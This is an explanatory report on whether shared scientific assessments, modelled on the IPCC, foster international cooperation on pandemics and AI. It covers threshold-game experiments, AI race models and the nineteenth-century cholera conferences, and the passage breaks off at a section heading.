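# Shared scientific assessment as a basis for cooperation on pandemics and AI

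## What a shared scientific assessment is

Governments that face a common danger, such as a new virus or a changing climate, often ask scientists for a joint account of the facts before they negotiate over what to do. They do this because protective measures are expensive and lose votes, and because they often first hear of a distant danger from another government, which has its own interests. If one state calls for a halt to trade because of an outbreak, its trading partners may suspect that it is exaggerating or wants a pretext to protect its farmers. Their doubt gives them a reason not to act. A government that doesn't want to act can also always feign doubt and say the evidence is incomplete. A review by scientists from many countries ought to remove both the sincere doubt and the excuse. Whether it does is an old question in international environmental politics, and it now arises for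 pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI).

A scientific assessment is an organised review of existing research in which experts set out for decision-makers what they know, what remains uncertain and where they disagree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such work, evaluates published research and does none of its own.

An assessment also differs from a consensus, though people often confuse the two. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus, which he defines as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that builds up over time. Every assessment synthesises evidence, and it may also record either a consensus or a split among experts. For AI, Bommasani found one leading example of synthesis, the International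 AI Safety Report, and no established process for forming a consensus. He wrote before the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025.

Most people who rely on an assessment, such as health ministers and diplomats, cannot check it by sequencing a virus or rerunning a climate model themselves. They depend on the scientists' epistemic authority, meaning the standing to have one's factual judgements accepted by others who cannot check them. Being right does not guarantee this authority, and scientists who have it can be wrong. It also varies with the audience. For example, a government may defer to its own country's virologists and distrust a rival's. Political scientists use a related term, epistemic community, for a network of experts who share causal beliefs and tests of validity, and whose advice shapes what governments think their interests are.

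### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Some assessments change what governments do, but many others are ignored. A widely used explanation comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, whose researchers included Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) argued that an assessment influences people only if they consider it credible, salient and legitimate. They consider it credible if they believe it is sound, salient if they find it useful for a decision at hand, and legitimate if they think its authors produced it fairly, involving the right people and considering the right concerns. Mitchell, Clark and Cash (2006) also addressed this theme in *Information and Influence*, a chapter in the project's 2006 book, *Global Environmental Assessments*.

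Clark and colleagues treat all three qualities as judgements that an audience makes about a report. The governments whose scientists wrote a report can therefore see it as perfectly legitimate while everyone else sees it as a rich countries' document. Clark and colleagues also write that an assessment needs enough of each quality, which an institution achieves through its rules on who participates, how to frame the problem and what to cover. The article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) went further, reporting that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three together.

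It is hard to make an assessment both credible and useful, because improving one quality can weaken the other. The IPCC's fourth report, published in 2007, left out the more extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were highly uncertain. The omission protected the report's credibility. But Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* recounts that the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and his co-authors objected that it did policymakers a disservice, since anyone responsible for a coastal city would want to know about a possible rise of several metres, however unlikely. Other researchers later examined a range of IPCC projections and concluded that the panel tends to err "on the side of least drama". Such caution does harm where the worst case should drive policy, as many people believe it should for both pandemics and AI.

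Legitimacy and credibility can also conflict, because governments trust a body more when it answers to them, but scientists trust it less. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this as the central dilemma: too much government involvement compromises the science, while complete isolation from governments leaves the findings irrelevant to policy.

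### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC addresses that dilemma by giving governments and scientists separate turns. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. The Panel itself consists of those states' representatives. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write each round of reports.

An IPCC report begins when experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau, the IPCC's elected leadership, meet to draft an outline. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the Panel, which is made up of member governments, then decides whether to go ahead and sets the scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but the Bureau selects them. It looks for a mix of disciplines, regions and genders, and of new and returning authors.

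The authors then write a first draft, which outside experts review. Any interested expert can register to take part. Experts and governments then comment at the same time on a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Only governments send written comments on the last version of the summary. According to the IPCC (2024) factsheet on review, the Sixth Assessment Report drew 206,478 comments, fewer than 14,000 of them in the final round for governments. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the answers. A sceptic can therefore look up how the authors answered an objection, which is a large part of the procedure's claim to credibility.

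The last step is the plenary session, where government delegates go through the summary line by line, with the authors in the room, until they agree on the text. According to the IPCC (2024) factsheet on approval, the authors are there to keep every change consistent with the underlying chapters. The chapters themselves go through a lighter process called acceptance, in which governments agree that the full report is comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its wording. The Synthesis Report, which brings together a whole round of assessment, is reviewed section by section. After the summary is approved, authors may adjust the chapters to match it, provided they list the changes in writing.

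Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and later amended, delegates must make every effort to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, the IPCC explains the differing views and, on request, records them; scientific differences go into the document itself. Formally, then, a single objector cannot block a finding. In practice, delegates bargain a good deal over wording because summaries are the IPCC's most circulated products, as *The Politics of Approval* points out, and their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and in negotiations.

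The line-by-line session is partly politics intruding on science, but it also achieves something that scientists writing alone could not. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence may not believe it, but it has given up the easiest way of disputing it later. Mahony interprets the endorsement as a public act of deference, in which states accept an authoritative description of the world even where its implications run against their own interests. At the end, governments share at least a text. They may also share a belief, but that is harder to observe.

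### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

The IPCC describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". According to the organisation's factsheet (IPCC, 2024), authors may project future climates under different scenarios, describe the risks and discuss what various responses would entail, but they do not tell policymakers what to do. For example, an author may write that a given path of emissions probably leads to a given warming, but not that governments should therefore tax coal.

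The line is harder to draw in many other cases. Mahony's main case is a chart known as the "burning embers". The UN climate convention commits states to avoiding "dangerous" interference with the climate but gives no temperature at which danger starts. For the third report, in 2001, authors drew bands of blurred colour to show how they judged various impacts to grow with warming, and left readers to decide what counted as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government objected that even implying the evidence could support such a decision came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the chart far too conservative about when danger might begin. When the next version was reviewed, an American reviewer said the chapter verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with the proposed 2°C limit. At a later approval session the United Kingdom, supported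 by Slovenia, asked for dotted lines to be removed from the chart so that it would look neutral.

Mahony concludes that there is no universal boundary between science and policy, so the IPCC's members have to keep negotiating one. His other example is more troubling, because nobody prescribed anything. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the fifth report relied heavily on the speculative technique of burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The authors offered it as one possible route. Since 2015 it has appeared increasingly in national plans, although it may be unproven and no public has agreed to it. The choice of which options to analyse can itself influence a government, and an expert body that assesses ways of managing AI or preventing outbreaks has to make the same kind of choice.

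### The price in time

This review is slow. A full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, by Oweke's figures. The current, seventh cycle began in July 2023, and the IPCC plans to release the cycle's final synthesis report by late 2029.

Governments have not agreed when the three main reports should appear. One camp, in which small island states and developed countries are prominent, wants all three in time for the global stocktake ending in late 2028, which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The other camp wants at least some of them later, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as among its most vocal members. Kenya has called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", because poorer countries need longer to review drafts and contribute research. Vanuatu, which is not rich either, answers that delay would deprive countries of the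 science just before they need it. Kenya's argument is about what Clark and colleagues call legitimacy, while Vanuatu's is about what they call salience.

It is hard to tell how much of the dispute is about fairness. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), Lisa Schipper, an author of the previous report, calls the refusal to set a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the talks for the Quaker UN Office, thinks the blocking governments have genuine concerns about equity. But she also noticed that small island states and many of the least developed countries, which have even less capacity, did not raise the same complaints about review periods. Rules meant to make an assessment fair can apparently also help a government that doesn't want the assessment.

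Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment (AR7). On 4 December 2026 they agreed a budget for 2027 but put the timetable off until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the global stocktake only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026, so by his reckoning the full set will be late.

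Climate policy can perhaps absorb a year's delay, but an outbreak can cross the world in weeks and AI systems change from month to month. An assessment of either on the IPCC's schedule would be out of date by the time it was published. Policymakers must therefore choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late, which people who work on AI policy call the evidence dilemma. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to report every year, which shortens the wait but leaves far less time for review than the IPCC has.

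### Pandemics and general-purpose AI

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, is the central institution for pandemics. The binding International Health Regulations require states to report outbreaks that could spread across borders. They also allow the WHO's Director-General to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The WHO has to judge a danger while it unfolds, and much of its information comes from the governments whose outbreaks it is judging. Both constraints affected its conduct in 2020.

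General-purpose AI systems can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Current systems write software, answer medical questions and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. The risks in dispute fall into three broad kinds. Misuse means using a system to cause harm, for instance to break into networks or get help with a biological weapon. Malfunction means that a system behaves in ways that neither its makers nor its users intended. Its extreme form is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Effects on society, such as lost jobs or the concentration of power in a few companies, can occur without misuse or malfunction. The evidence for the three is uneven. Misuse can be documented through victims and police records, whereas the worst forms of loss of control have not happened, and experts disagree about whether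 they could.

### Three claims about shared knowledge

People who call for international assessments of dangers such as pandemics and AI rely on one of three claims about what shared knowledge does, but they often don't make clear which one.

The boldest claim about shared scientific knowledge is that it is sufficient for cooperation, so governments will act together once they accept the same account of a danger. One clear case of governments that accepted the facts and still failed to act together would refute it. A different claim is that shared knowledge is necessary, so governments will not cooperate until they agree on the facts. Agreements that states reached while their scientists still disagreed would be evidence against that claim.

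The modest claim is that shared knowledge helps under certain conditions. It is the easiest of the three claims to defend, but also the easiest to make meaningless, because almost any outcome fits it unless its defenders name the conditions beforehand. Credibility, salience and legitimacy are obvious candidates. Others depend on the problem: how much states must give up to cooperate, whether a single state can spoil the effort for the rest, how fast the danger arrives, and how far the experts agree. Virology and AI risk differ most on expert agreement. In 2020 virologists could draw on laboratory tests and long-established theory, even as others fiercely attacked them. AI researchers have no comparable common ground on loss of control.

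## Models and laboratory experiments on cooperation under scientific uncertainty

Laboratory experiments can test whether shared knowledge is sufficient for cooperation better than history can. Governments that accept the same facts still differ in wealth, interests and how far they trust each other, whereas an experimenter can give every player identical facts, vary how precise those facts are, and measure how much each player pays. Most of these experiments were designed with climate change in mind. Players who agreed on all the facts often failed to cooperate when the facts were vague, which suggests that shared knowledge is not sufficient.

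### Two kinds of game

In the prisoners' dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would get lighter sentences if neither confessed than if both did. International pollution often poses the same problem. Each country pays the whole cost of cutting its own emissions but shares the benefit with everyone, so each gains by leaving the cuts to others.

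A coordination game rewards people for doing what the others do. Suppose two people want to push a car out of the mud and neither can move it alone. Pushing alone is wasted effort, but neither has a reason to stop while the other is pushing. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The car game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both people push and one in which neither does. The prisoners' dilemma has only one, in which both suspects confess.

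Talking helps two people who need each other's help to push a stalled car much more than it helps two suspects being questioned separately by the police. A promise to push is believable because someone who expects help wants to push anyway, but a suspect who promises to stay silent would gain by breaking the promise. Diplomats mostly talk, so it matters a great deal which of these two situations their governments are in. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, argued that this can depend on how precisely scientists can locate the point at which a danger begins.

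### How a known threshold changes the incentives

Their model starts from an ordinary prisoners' dilemma and adds a catastrophe. Countries can cut emissions cheaply up to a limit, and beyond it only by expensive means such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each unit cut slows gradual climate change, which benefits every country a little. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a large loss. Cheap cuts alone cannot reach that threshold.

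In the laboratory version, ten players buy poker chips for a common pool. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip in the pool pays €0.05 to every player.

Without the catastrophe, a cheap chip costs its buyer ten cents and returns five cents to each of the ten players, so a selfish player buys none, although the group would get fifty cents from it. If everyone bought ten cheap chips, each would spend €1 and receive €5. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns fifty cents to the whole group, so nobody should buy one. With N players, a benefit b to each player per chip, and costs c_A and c_B for cheap and expensive chips, the model requires c_B > bN > c_A > b, which here is 1 > 0.5 > 0.1 > 0.05.

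If every player loses €15 when the group gives fewer than 150 chips, the game becomes a coordination problem. An equal share is fifteen chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost a player €6 and return €7.50 if everyone gives the same. If the other nine give their share, a player who withholds the five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15.25, made up of €0.25 from the pool and €15 from the catastrophe. Withholding all fifteen saves €6 but loses €15.75. A player who expects the others to give their share therefore has no reason to give less. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player cannot reach 150 alone, but every player is better off when all give fifteen.

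The incentive disappears if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, because no single chip then decides the outcome. Once the group has given 100, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. The pool adds €0.05, so a dear chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2.00 to the ten players together. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips and avoid the catastrophe, but each player is €0.80 better off for every dear chip he or she doesn't buy, so the players are back in a prisoners' dilemma. Cheap chips don't help either, because they total only 100, and at 100 the catastrophe is still certain.

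Economists and climate scientists distinguish this threshold uncertainty from impact uncertainty, or uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be. In the model, impact uncertainty does little harm to cooperation. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold stays at 150, a player who withholds five expensive chips saves only €5 and loses at least €10.25.

### The 2012 experiment

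These predictions are for people who care only about money and calculate well. To see what real people would do, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and had them play in groups of ten. Ten groups played with a fixed threshold and a fixed loss. The other thirty faced an uncertain loss, an uncertain threshold, or both. The instructions didn't mention climate change. Before paying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, but none was binding. After the payments, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to set any uncertain values. The students played five practice rounds with changing partners, then played once for cash.

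Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe, compared with none of the 20 that didn't know it. Groups gave an average of 151 chips when everything was certain and 77 when only the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about impact made no significant difference. All ten groups that faced it alone succeeded, and groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty gave about 80 chips on average. Luck played a small part in the failures, because four of the groups that failed had given enough to have some chance of escape, at best one in five, but all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

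As the model predicts, pledges did not secure contributions when the threshold was uncertain. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did (166 chips against 152, on average) and pledged slightly more, but gave about half as much. Of those who faced only threshold uncertainty, 82% gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of those under full certainty gave at least what they had pledged. Even a group that knew the threshold could fail if one member gave far less than promised, as happened in the two such groups that failed.

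Only about 30% of players gave nothing towards an unknown threshold, although theory predicted that everyone would. A slightly larger share gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy at ten cents each instead of a euro. Many people seem willing to be generous only at the lower price.

Everyone in a group knew the same odds, and the students' answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggest that they understood them, so confusion or disagreement can't explain the failures. The groups failed despite sharing a perfect account of the facts, because those facts gave each member a reason to pay less than the group needed.

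### How precise the science must be

Science rarely supplies an exact threshold, so it matters how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived the widest range of uncertainty at which a player still gains by contributing. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, each chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R. A chip that costs €1 is then worth €15/R plus €0.05 to its buyer, so it repays its price only if R is no more than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In general, the limit on R is X/(c_B − b), where X is each player's loss in the catastrophe, c_B is the chip's price, and b is the buyer's direct return from it.

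They compared five versions of the game, with ten groups of ten students in each. All five had an average threshold of 150.

| Threshold | Value of a dear chip to its buyer | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
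| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of escape. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. The outcomes for the fixed threshold and the widest range are identical to those of 2012, so they probably come from the same sessions rather than a replication, and the new evidence comes from the three ranges in between.

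The figure of 15.8 chips applies only to this game, but the formula behind it implies more generally that cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If the catastrophe cost each player €95 instead of €15, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and buying an expensive chip would still just break even. An assessment that couldn't locate a threshold might therefore still help by convincing governments that the catastrophe would be much worse than they had supposed. The 2012 result on impact uncertainty doesn't contradict this, because Barrett and Dannenberg made the loss uncertain without changing its average.

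### Early warnings

Players in both of these experiments paid only once, whereas governments decide repeatedly, and the science usually improves along the way. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a group that starts in ignorance can still succeed if its information improves. They recruited 240 people on the University of Western Australia campus and put them in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

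Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, without advance notice, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed by 70%, to between $84 and $156, and others learned that it had narrowed by 90%, to between $108 and $132.

The vague warning, which cut uncertainty by 70%, had no significant effect. The precise warning, which cut uncertainty by 90%, restored contributions. Groups that received it gave $124 on average, compared with $101 for groups without a warning and $119 for groups that had known the threshold all along. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% when groups knew the threshold from the start, 42% with no warning, 38% after the vague warning and 61% after the precise one. The precise warning's effect on safety is less clear than its effect on contributions, because with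 only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant.

Most of the groups that got the precise warning also aimed too low. They proposed a total of about $120, the middle of the range, which left roughly an even chance of disaster. A total of $132 would have eliminated the risk, at about $22 per player, but only two groups in ten reached it. The players apparently treated the best estimate as a target. Scientists who write assessments may therefore need to give the top of a range as much prominence as the middle.

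Wide uncertainty harmed cooperation less in this experiment than in the Magdeburg one, where it left groups with almost no chance of success. One reason may be that seeing others pay each round sustains trust that pledges alone cannot. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differ in group size, prices and payoffs.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) then studied a warning that the threshold is harder to meet than people thought. They recruited 750 adults online, with an average age of about 40, and formed 25 groups of five for each of six versions of the experiment. Each player had 40 tokens. The low threshold averaged 100 tokens, half the group's total, and the high one averaged 150. They counted how many groups reached these averages.

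Uncertainty reduced cooperation, as it usually does, when the threshold was high. Of the groups that knew they needed 150 tokens, 64% reached that total, compared with 28% of those that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Uncertainty had little effect when the threshold was low. All the groups that knew they needed 100 tokens reached that total, as did 80% of those that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150. Total contributions did not differ significantly between the two low-threshold versions, and the difference in success rates fell just short of significance.

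Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this result to the range of possible thresholds, which was narrower than in earlier repeated games. They calculate that a group facing a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens does best by contributing about 119 in total, so players who pursue the common good have no reason to give less than those who know they need 100. This explanation may well be right, and it also means that threshold uncertainty doesn't always destroy cooperation and that the stark results from Magdeburg depend partly on the prices and range used there.

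While 64% of the groups succeeded, the rest knew exactly how much they had to pay to avoid disaster and didn't pay it, because it was three quarters of their money. Hurlstone and colleagues believe that this is the first experimental evidence that certainty alone may not be enough when the threshold is high.

The warnings came in the middle of the game, to groups that had started with the range of 50 to 150. They raised contributions sharply, and nearly all the warned groups passed 100 tokens. But only 28% reached 150 after a warning that the threshold lay between 135 and 165, and 36% after a warning of 145 to 155. Neither figure is significantly higher than the 28% for groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. The rules made it hard to catch up, because a group that had given 60 tokens by halfway needed 90 of the 100 it could still give to reach 150.

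### When information speeds up a race

In all these games, the players learn about nature. Theorists who study competition in AI have found that learning about a rival can have the opposite effect.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a degree of enmity, from 0, if they don't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

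Armstrong and colleagues describe a curse of too much information, in which the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about capabilities. In their model, suppose two teams have the maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams reduce safety to stay in the race, and the risk rises to one in three. If both capabilities are public, the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind sacrifices safety to stay ahead.

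The curse does not hold in every case, since open information can be safer than private information when the teams are less hostile and capability matters little. Complete ignorance is always safest, but it is hardly practical as a policy because laboratories would have to be unaware of their own capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins by letting luck affect the outcome. They found that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory very likely. In other races, public information is safer on balance because states that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to cut corners on safety.

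Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with missiles and satellites. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have slowed the race. On the other hand, the launch of Sputnik was real and public, and it set off the space race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

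A newer model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), combines the race with an unknown threshold. Two firms earn more as their technology advances, but each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so they face a coordination game, as did the students who knew the threshold.

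Yet the firms in this model, which know how the risk grows but not where the threshold for disaster lies, can still stop in time if each sees at once what the other does. A firm that stops can then count on its rival to notice and stop too. If firms are slow to learn of a stop, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm that suspects its rival would never stop has little reason to stop itself. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can even do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. For rivals of this kind, inspectors may be more useful than better estimates of the threshold.

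Some facts about the technology can also encourage a race. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states are more inclined to race when they are certain that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be built. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side is sure it could win. A scientific panel that settled whether superintelligence can be built would remove that doubt.

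Warnings about danger carry a similar risk because they can also reveal a developer's progress. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the need for fixes but also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it, after which a rival decides whether to speed up. Confirmation of the hazard makes speeding up less attractive to the rival, but the rival also infers that the laboratory may have made progress. If dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress, some warnings lead the rival to accelerate. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the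 most to lose from this response.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings also reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason for publishing is to prevent one that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory publishes only if it expects the protection to outweigh the added risk from a faster rival. This reduction is no longer guaranteed if an outside body pays or otherwise rewards laboratories for reporting, because they may then publish warnings that do more harm than good.

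There is less experimental evidence on races than on thresholds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put more than 300 people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player one and a half steps instead of one, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who knew this risk could reach 90% behaved no more safely than those who knew it could reach 60%. They responded more to each other than to the size of the risk, tending to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in an exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of being behind was not significant in every version of that analysis. The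 setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the players had no shared catastrophe to avert.

These race models are consistent with the threshold experiments because they concern a different kind of knowledge. The students in Magdeburg needed to know where the danger lay in order to cooperate, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams do harm when they know who is ahead. An international assessment of AI can hardly supply one kind of knowledge without the other. For example, to show that AI systems can break into computer networks, it has to report what the best systems can do, and other developers will read this and learn who is ahead.

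### What the players never had to argue about

Most players in the threshold games were students, playing for a few tens of euros or dollars. The 2026 online experiment drew on a broader public, but its players were not negotiators either. Diplomats answer to ministries, which answer to voters and industries that want different things. The players in each game also started with equal money and faced equal losses, whereas countries differ in wealth and in how much they could lose.

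A bigger problem with applying these experiments to shared assessment is that all the players accepted the same probability distribution, because the experimenter announced it. No player suspected the experimenter of exaggerating the threat to protect a domestic industry, or brought in a rival expert. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the information was credible and legitimate from the start. The experiments therefore measure the value of an assessment that every government believes, but they don't show how a panel could earn that belief.

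A calculation based on the Magdeburg game suggests how much agreement about the threshold matters. Suppose the true threshold is 150 chips, but six of the ten players are convinced that it is 100. Those six have no reason to give more than their ten cheap chips each, or 60 in total. The other four have twenty chips each, so they can give at most 80. The group reaches only 140 and suffers the catastrophe. If five players held the mistaken belief, the group could reach 150, but only if the other five gave every chip they had. If an assessment persuaded everyone that the threshold was 150, each player would need to give fifteen chips, which students in the experiment usually managed.

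None of the threshold experiments had players who disagreed about the facts, so the experiments can't test whether shared knowledge is necessary for cooperation. But they are evidence that it isn't sufficient, since groups with identical information failed, some even when they knew the exact threshold.

### Pandemics and AI as threshold games

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest applying their model to one medical problem, the level of antibiotic use beyond which a disease becomes resistant. The model fits this problem well because every country's consumption adds to the same total and nobody knows what the limit is.

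A new outbreak fits the chip game less well. It has a threshold of sorts, since an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. But countries' efforts don't simply add up. One player can make up for another's low contribution by buying more chips, but a strict quarantine in one country can't make up for an uncontrolled outbreak in another, so the weakest response can undo the rest. Once the virus has arrived, a government also has good reason to protect its own people whatever others do. Free-riding is more tempting earlier, when a country must decide whether to report an outbreak. Reporting may reduce its trade and travel, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours, and better virology does little to change that.

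The closest thing to a catastrophic threshold in AI is a level of capability beyond which people lose control of a system. Harm from misuse and job losses is more likely to grow gradually, so the plain prisoners' dilemma may be a better comparison for those risks. Even for loss of control, the chip game is an imperfect match, because the danger depends on how far the leading developer goes, as in Fudenberg and Koh, rather than on everyone's combined restraint. If nine developers stop and a tenth carries on, the nine can't make up for it with extra restraint.

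There is also no agreed range for the AI threshold like the students' 100 to 200, and experts disagree about whether a threshold exists at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that racing would encourage secrecy, making the risks harder to debate in public. By the arithmetic of the chip game, uncertainty this wide should prevent cooperation unless the expected loss is enormous. Those who worry most about loss of control believe it is enormous, because they think losing control of AI could kill everyone. Cooperation on AI may therefore depend more on whether governments come to share that belief than on whether scientists can find the threshold.

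## Historical cases: cholera, ozone and climate

The governments that met in Paris in 1851 to discuss cholera had no agreed set of facts to start from, unlike the students in Magdeburg. Cholera, which causes diarrhoea so severe that it can kill within hours, had swept through Europe twice since 1830, and doctors still disagreed about whether the sick spread it. Governments held eleven of these International Sanitary Conferences between 1851 and 1903. Some scholars take them as evidence that cooperation has to wait for agreement on the facts. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer and more than three decades of climate negotiations are further tests of that claim, and of the stronger claim that agreement on the facts is enough for cooperation.

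### Four decades of disagreement over cholera

The governments met in Paris because disease controls were disrupting trade. Each port set its own rules for quarantine, the compulsory detention of ships and people suspected of carrying disease, so shipowners could not predict how long a cargo would be held offshore. Merchants were hurt most by these rules and pressed their governments to act, as Fidler recounts in *The globalization of public health*. Twelve governments sent delegates, some of them doctors and some diplomats.

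Contagionists believed that infected people carried cholera from place to place, and relied on quarantine. Anti-contagionists blamed a miasma, or poison in the local environment, and preferred to clean up cities and inspect ships. The division largely followed commercial interests. According to *Cholera Quarantine and Territorial Sovereignty in the Age of Imperialism* (Howland, 2016), Britain, often with France, opposed quarantine in the interests of free trade, while Spain, the Ottoman Empire and other Mediterranean states used it to protect themselves. The first conference drafted a convention, but it led only to a treaty between France, Portugal and Sardinia in 1853.

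Filippo Pacini identified the cholera bacterium in 1854, in an Italian paper that hardly anyone read. A year later John Snow published evidence that contaminated drinking water had spread the disease in London. Berridge, Loughlin and Herring note in *Historical Dimensions of Global Health Governance* that Snow's work had no effect on the next conference, in 1859. The Bavarian scientist Max von Pettenkofer had more influence. He held that cholera spread through soil containing excrement and struck people who were susceptible to it. Even after Robert Koch identified the bacterium again in 1883, the 1885 conference in Rome proceeded as earlier ones had.

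When delegates could not agree, they usually let each port do as it thought best. Three conferences each approved sanitation, a short quarantine for observation and a strict quarantine of several days. The doctors did agree that cholera takes five or six days to incubate, and they recommended detaining ships for no more than seven days.

Governments finally signed a series of treaties between 1892 and 1903, while bacteriologists were working out the causes of the three diseases on the conferences' agenda.

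| Date | Science and outbreaks | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| 1883–84 | Koch identifies the cholera bacterium | None |
| January 1892 | | Venice: cholera controls at the Suez Canal |
| August 1892 | Cholera epidemic in Hamburg | |
| 1893 | | Dresden: European states to notify each other of cholera |
| 1894 | Researchers in Hong Kong identify the plague bacterium | Paris: controls on ships carrying pilgrims to Mecca |
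| 1897 | | Venice: plague |
| 1898–1900 | Evidence that rat fleas carry plague and mosquitoes carry yellow fever | |
| 1903 | | Paris: a single convention replaces the earlier ones |

### Cooper's argument

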